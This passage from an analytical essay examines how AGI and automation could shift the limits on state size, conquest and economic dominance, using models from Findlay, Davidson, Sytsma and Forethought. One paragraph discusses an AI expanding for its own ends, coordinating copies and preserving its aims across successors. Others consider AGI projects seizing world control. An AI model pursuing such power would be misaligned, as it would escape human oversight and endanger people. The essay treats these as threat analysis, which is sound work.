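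Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, share this concern about surveillance and control, but also warn that private groups with AGI could instead become strong enough to weaken the state. Which danger is greater depends largely on who has the technology. Shulman noted that the same loyal copies could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

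The ruler would remain a weak point as long as he was mortal. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. They also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, some of which loyal AI might remove.

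An AI that expanded for its own ends would have no human principal to betray, but it would still have to delegate. Whether it could trust its copies depends on what it wants. If it wants the world to be a certain way, its copies want the same thing and can cooperate. If it wants to survive or to hold power itself, each copy wants that for itself, and they become rivals. Finnveden and colleagues make this point about human emulations, which might each pursue their own happiness. The AI's copies could also drift apart if they worked in different places for years, as copies serving a ruler would.

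Successors are a harder problem. An AI that builds a more capable system has to give that system the right aims and check that the system has them, which is the same alignment problem that people face with AI. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the aims of the last, the chance that the original aims survive ten generations is only about 60 per cent. The AI could avoid this risk by making only exact copies of itself, but rivals that accepted the risk might then overtake it.

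## Whether AI would remove the other limits

An empire with perfectly loyal administrators would still have to conquer land, hold it and make it profitable. In Findlay's model, a tribe has a limited number of people to divide between working and soldiering, so each additional soldier means one fewer worker. AGI combined with robots would loosen this limit, because a state could manufacture both workers and soldiers.

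### Labour that a state can build

The following extension of Findlay's model is only an illustration and does not come from his work. Suppose that each unit of labour, in the fields or in the army, costs w a year to build and run. For any territory T, the state picks the number of workers that leaves it the most after paying for them. Call what each unit of land then earns π(w). One more soldier wins T′(A) units of land and costs w, so expansion stops where

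π(w) · T′(A) = w

Take the earlier formula for output, Q = √(L·T), and let territory be T = √A. The best number of workers is L = T/(4w²). They produce T/(2w) and cost half of that, so each unit of land earns 1/(4w). An extra soldier wins 1/(2√A) units of land. Putting these into the stopping condition gives

T = 1/(8w²) and A = 1/(64w⁴)

Halving w therefore quadruples the best territory and takes sixteen times the army.

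| Cost of labour (w) | Territory | Soldiers | Workers | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 156 | 313 | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 500 | 125 |
| 0.025 | 200 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The marginal rule still applies, but the limit is much larger. Cheap labour makes soldiers cheaper and the land they win more profitable. There are still two workers for every soldier, as in Findlay's tribe, but the population no longer limits the total number of workers and soldiers.

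How far the limit moves depends on how hard land is to win. If holding twice the land took sixteen times the army, halving w would enlarge the territory by only about 59 per cent. And w cannot fall to zero, because the state would still have to obtain metal and power for its machines.

### Land without subjects

Brooks argued that an advanced economy is hard to exploit because so much of its wealth depends on skilled people. Automation would weaken that argument. Suppose a region produces 100 a year, of which 70 pays for its people's work and 30 is the return on land, energy and minerals. A conqueror who has to pay the going rate for the work gets 30. If holding the region costs 40, he loses money. If machines costing 20 a year could do all the work, he could bring his own and get 80, even if the inhabitants refused to cooperate.

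The nearest historical parallel is states that live on land rents, meaning income from owning land and what lies under it. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) connects this kind of income to a continuing economic motive for conquest, even though conquest has become less profitable overall. An automated economy might come to resemble the economies of these states, though they differ from industrial states in more than their source of income.

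In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) take up the harder puzzle of why powerful countries have also stopped conquering weak ones whose wealth would be easy to extract. They argue that productivity has two opposing effects: a productive country gives up more output for each worker or machine it diverts to conquest, but it needs to divert fewer of them. If factories could build automated workers as well as machines, in whatever numbers the state would pay for, diverting one would cost only the price of a replacement. Automation would then remove much of the first effect and leave the second.

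The usual reply is that trade would still cost less than war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and people, and the model also covers conflict between states. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100. The stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker, so both prefer any deal that gives the stronger between 60 and 80. If automated armies cut the cost of war to 1 each, the range narrows to between 69 and 71 but doesn't disappear.

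This is a good reason to expect less fighting than a simple comparison of costs and yields suggests, but it doesn't mean the weaker state will keep its land. A state that could seize a mine cheaply has little reason to pay full price for the ore, so the deal may be closer to tribute, with the weaker state handing over ore under threat of invasion.

Goldstein stresses that such deals also break down when power is shifting. If the stronger state's chance of winning will rise to 95 per cent next year, it could then demand at least 85 and leave its neighbour with no more than 15. The neighbour can expect 20 from fighting now, so it may attack first unless someone can hold the stronger state to a promise of restraint. Rapid progress in AI could produce shifts of this size.

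Automation could also reduce how much states need one another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots and cheap solar power make countries more self-sufficient, so diplomacy through trade becomes less effective. This seems more likely late in the process of automation than early. A country with the first AGI but few robots would want other countries' factories and workers, and could gain a lot by trading with them. Once its robots could build more robots, it would need foreign partners mainly for raw materials.

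Rulers would also need fewer of their own subjects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments will come under pressure to automate because those that rely on people for defence and production may fall behind. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, rulers who need fewer supporters build larger states. People in those states would bear a higher heterogeneity cost but would have lost most of their power to make the ruler consider it.

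### Automated forces and cheap drones

Automated weapons let a few people command a large force. According to Small Wars Journal, the American defence research agency DARPA found that one person could control 110 drones 97 per cent of the time, and China soon announced that one soldier could control 200. Neither figure measures how well the drones would do against a capable enemy.

A government that sends machines to a distant war also has fewer deaths to explain at home. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that this makes wars easier to start and to escalate. Hulme and Gartzke thought that American support for distant wars faded partly because voters cared little about them, and this indifference would matter less if machines did the fighting. In Boulding's formula, these changes reduce the strength an army loses with distance,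 which moves the boundary in favour of the stronger side. Armies would still need supply lines, since machines need power and spare parts.

The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (2026) argues the opposite. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in cargo trucks to strike Russian bombers as far away as Siberia. Twelve days later, Israel launched drones from inside Iran to destroy radar and missile sites just before a bombing campaign. Large states had long relied on distance to protect whatever lay far from the border. If small groups can buy similar weapons, they could attack power stations and water plants that an army would have had to fight to reach.

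This would remove one advantage of size, that a larger state has less border to guard per acre. If an attack can begin anywhere, the state has to guard the interior too, and the number of power stations and airfields grows roughly with area. The cost of guarding each acre then stays the same however large the state becomes.

The two operations are weaker evidence about small groups, because governments with capable intelligence services carried them out. The New Atlantis also acknowledges that Ukraine's strike did not change the front line. These drones can destroy things deep inside a country but don't occupy it, so they do more to make land harder to hold than to help anyone take it.

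The effect would probably differ from place to place. The New Atlantis expects fragile states to lose control of whole regions, where warlords or companies backed by great powers might govern much as the Hudson's Bay Company once did in North America. Rich states could respond by hardening their borders and using AI to watch their own people constantly. A great power might then be very secure at home but still find a hostile province too expensive to hold, unless the same surveillance worked there. Superior military technology might not make the province easier to hold, since such dominance has sometimes brought more terrorism and low-level conflict, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*.

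### Outgrowing the world without conquest

A state might be able to dominate others without taking their land. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Countries have recently grown at roughly constant rates, and if two countries grow equally fast, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. With AGI, a country could use its output to build more labour, which would produce more output to build still more labour. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

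His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is then proportional to output. The table shows a leader that starts with 60 per cent of world output, with k at 0.001, so that the leader first grows at 6 per cent a year and everyone else, trading as a single economy, at 4 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
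|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon afterwards the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can describe only a period before growth runs into other limits.

If the leader had started with 25 per cent, roughly America's present share, the others could have formed a trading bloc and outgrown it. Davidson's argument therefore requires the leader to have more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and the United States and its allies together already exceed half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced computer chips alone. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would be unchanged, and at such growth rates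 it would soon recover.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The Chinese company DeepSeek built on American training methods for its R1 model. American AI companies would also compete to sell their systems abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so foreign factories would build many of the new robots. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

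Copying might still be too slow to help rivals. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster and a rival's engineers still needed six months to copy a new machine, the leader would in that time make as much progress as it used to make in fifty years. A rival with comparable AI could copy much faster, so diffusion should help countries just behind the leader more than those far behind.

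If technology has a ceiling, even a huge lead would be temporary, because other countries would eventually reach that ceiling too. Davidson suggests a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that the leader could do this without fighting anyone or making other countries poorer in absolute terms. If each country claimed space in proportion to its output, the claims would preserve an existing lead but not create one.

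Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, and this omission may be the weakest part of the case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth as a cause of war. Countries that expected their share of world output to fall from 40 per cent to 2 per cent would have the same reason to act early as the weaker state in the bargaining example.

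### Simulating a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for RAND, models when an early lead in AGI grows and when it fades. It tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and computing hardware. The gaps can widen because better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI, and because higher income pays for more hardware. They can narrow as technology spreads to the follower and markets become saturated.

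When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the gap in quality, x, and the gap in use, z, change according to

change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z

If λₓ and λ_z are negative, each gap would shrink without the other. The lead can still grow if each gap widens the other enough, which happens when βρ exceeds λₓλ_z. Suppose each gap alone would shrink by 20 per cent a year, so λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, two equal gaps shrink by 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow by 10 per cent a year, even though technology is spreading as fast as before.

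Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, and varied how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded to it.

| Head start | Investment response | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
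| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the lead faded. Of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI (λₓ > 0 in the model).

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so they are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations had an intelligence explosion from the start, and in this model a positive λₓ always makes the lead grow. The 82 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap without an intelligence explosion are more informative. Nearly all of them did so because the leader reinvested its income in hardware.

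The cause also affects whether a follower can recover. Sytsma tested a strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and hardware acquisition, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The package prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of cases with one.

Sytsma assumes that AGI is aligned, so the model leaves out the possibility that the leading state loses control of the systems that produce its lead. It also leaves out trade in goods, new alliances and war. Its equations set no limit on the gap between states, but Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever. The report also makes clear that even a 100-fold lead in income would not by itself let a state command others.

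### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how economic and technical dominance might lead to political dominance. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions the AGI follows. A large enough intelligence explosion would give the project superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. With superintelligence, it might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing similar systems. Unless rivals checked it soon, the project would become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned this.

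The argument depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, how little the project needs from outsiders, and who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and seize control. A single government's project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they received access to the AI. A coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be much harder to restrain.

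Forethought presents this as work in progress and doesn't claim it is the most likely outcome. The argument seems plausible if progress is sudden and concentrated, but much weaker if a second project is a few months behind. Countries outside the project that fear this outcome could also help prevent it by stealing the project's AI or attacking its computers, so Forethought recommends giving them large benefits and believable assurances that they will keep their sovereignty.

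Easy copying would also cause trouble inside such a government. If every digital citizen had a vote, the country that copied its citizens fastest could take control. Forethought therefore favours fixed voting shares for countries, though these could become very unfair as populations changed.

### Matter, distance and rivals

A government of the whole Earth would still have finite matter and energy. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply the energy available by more than a billion, but that is only about 30 doublings. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that limit in little more than a generation.

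Expanding to other stars would not sustain that pace. A state that expands at nearly the speed of light controls a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. Growing from 10 to 20 light years in radius multiplies the volume by eight, but growing from 100 to 110, which takes as long, adds only a third.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, doubts that an advanced civilisation would want to spread across the galaxy. He contrasts such an "empire-state" with a "city-state" that stays compact and uses its resources well, and he expects travel between the stars to keep requiring a lot of resources. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. That figure covers only the minimum energy for launch, and the probes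 would also have to slow down and build something useful when they arrived.

Ćirković also argues that a civilisation can use what it has much more efficiently. Fusion in a star turns less than 1 per cent of the star's mass into usable energy, and the gravity of the dead star holds at least ten times as much. But better methods would also make distant stars more valuable, so efficiency alone wouldn't necessarily stop expansion. Ćirković adds that beings who no longer reproduce biologically would lose the urge to spread. Some might, but a single civilisation that kept the urge could still build an empire.

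He treats the absence of visible galactic empires as weak support for his view. There would also be none to see if nobody else existed. His later review, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), describes a related proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that the difficulty of sustaining rapid growth keeps civilisations compact or makes them expand very slowly.

Signal delay is a firmer limit. Ćirković argues that delay, limited bandwidth and noise make a civilisation less efficient once it grows beyond some size. Light takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun but more than four years from the next nearest star. If a colony there rebelled, help sent from the Earth at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive about 46 years after the revolt began. Loyal copies could govern the colony without waiting for orders, but the centre could not correct them quickly if their aims drifted. A space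 empire might therefore share a purpose over great distances while its central government directed only a small region.

Rivals with the same technology can stop an empire much closer to home. In the built-labour example, let territory be T = c√A, where c again measures how effective the state's soldiers are against the enemy. The best territory becomes

T = c²/(8w²)

If the state halves its cost of labour while its neighbours stay the same, its territory grows from 12.5 to 50. If its neighbours' machines also halve c, its territory goes back to 12.5, but holding it takes 625 soldiers instead of 156.
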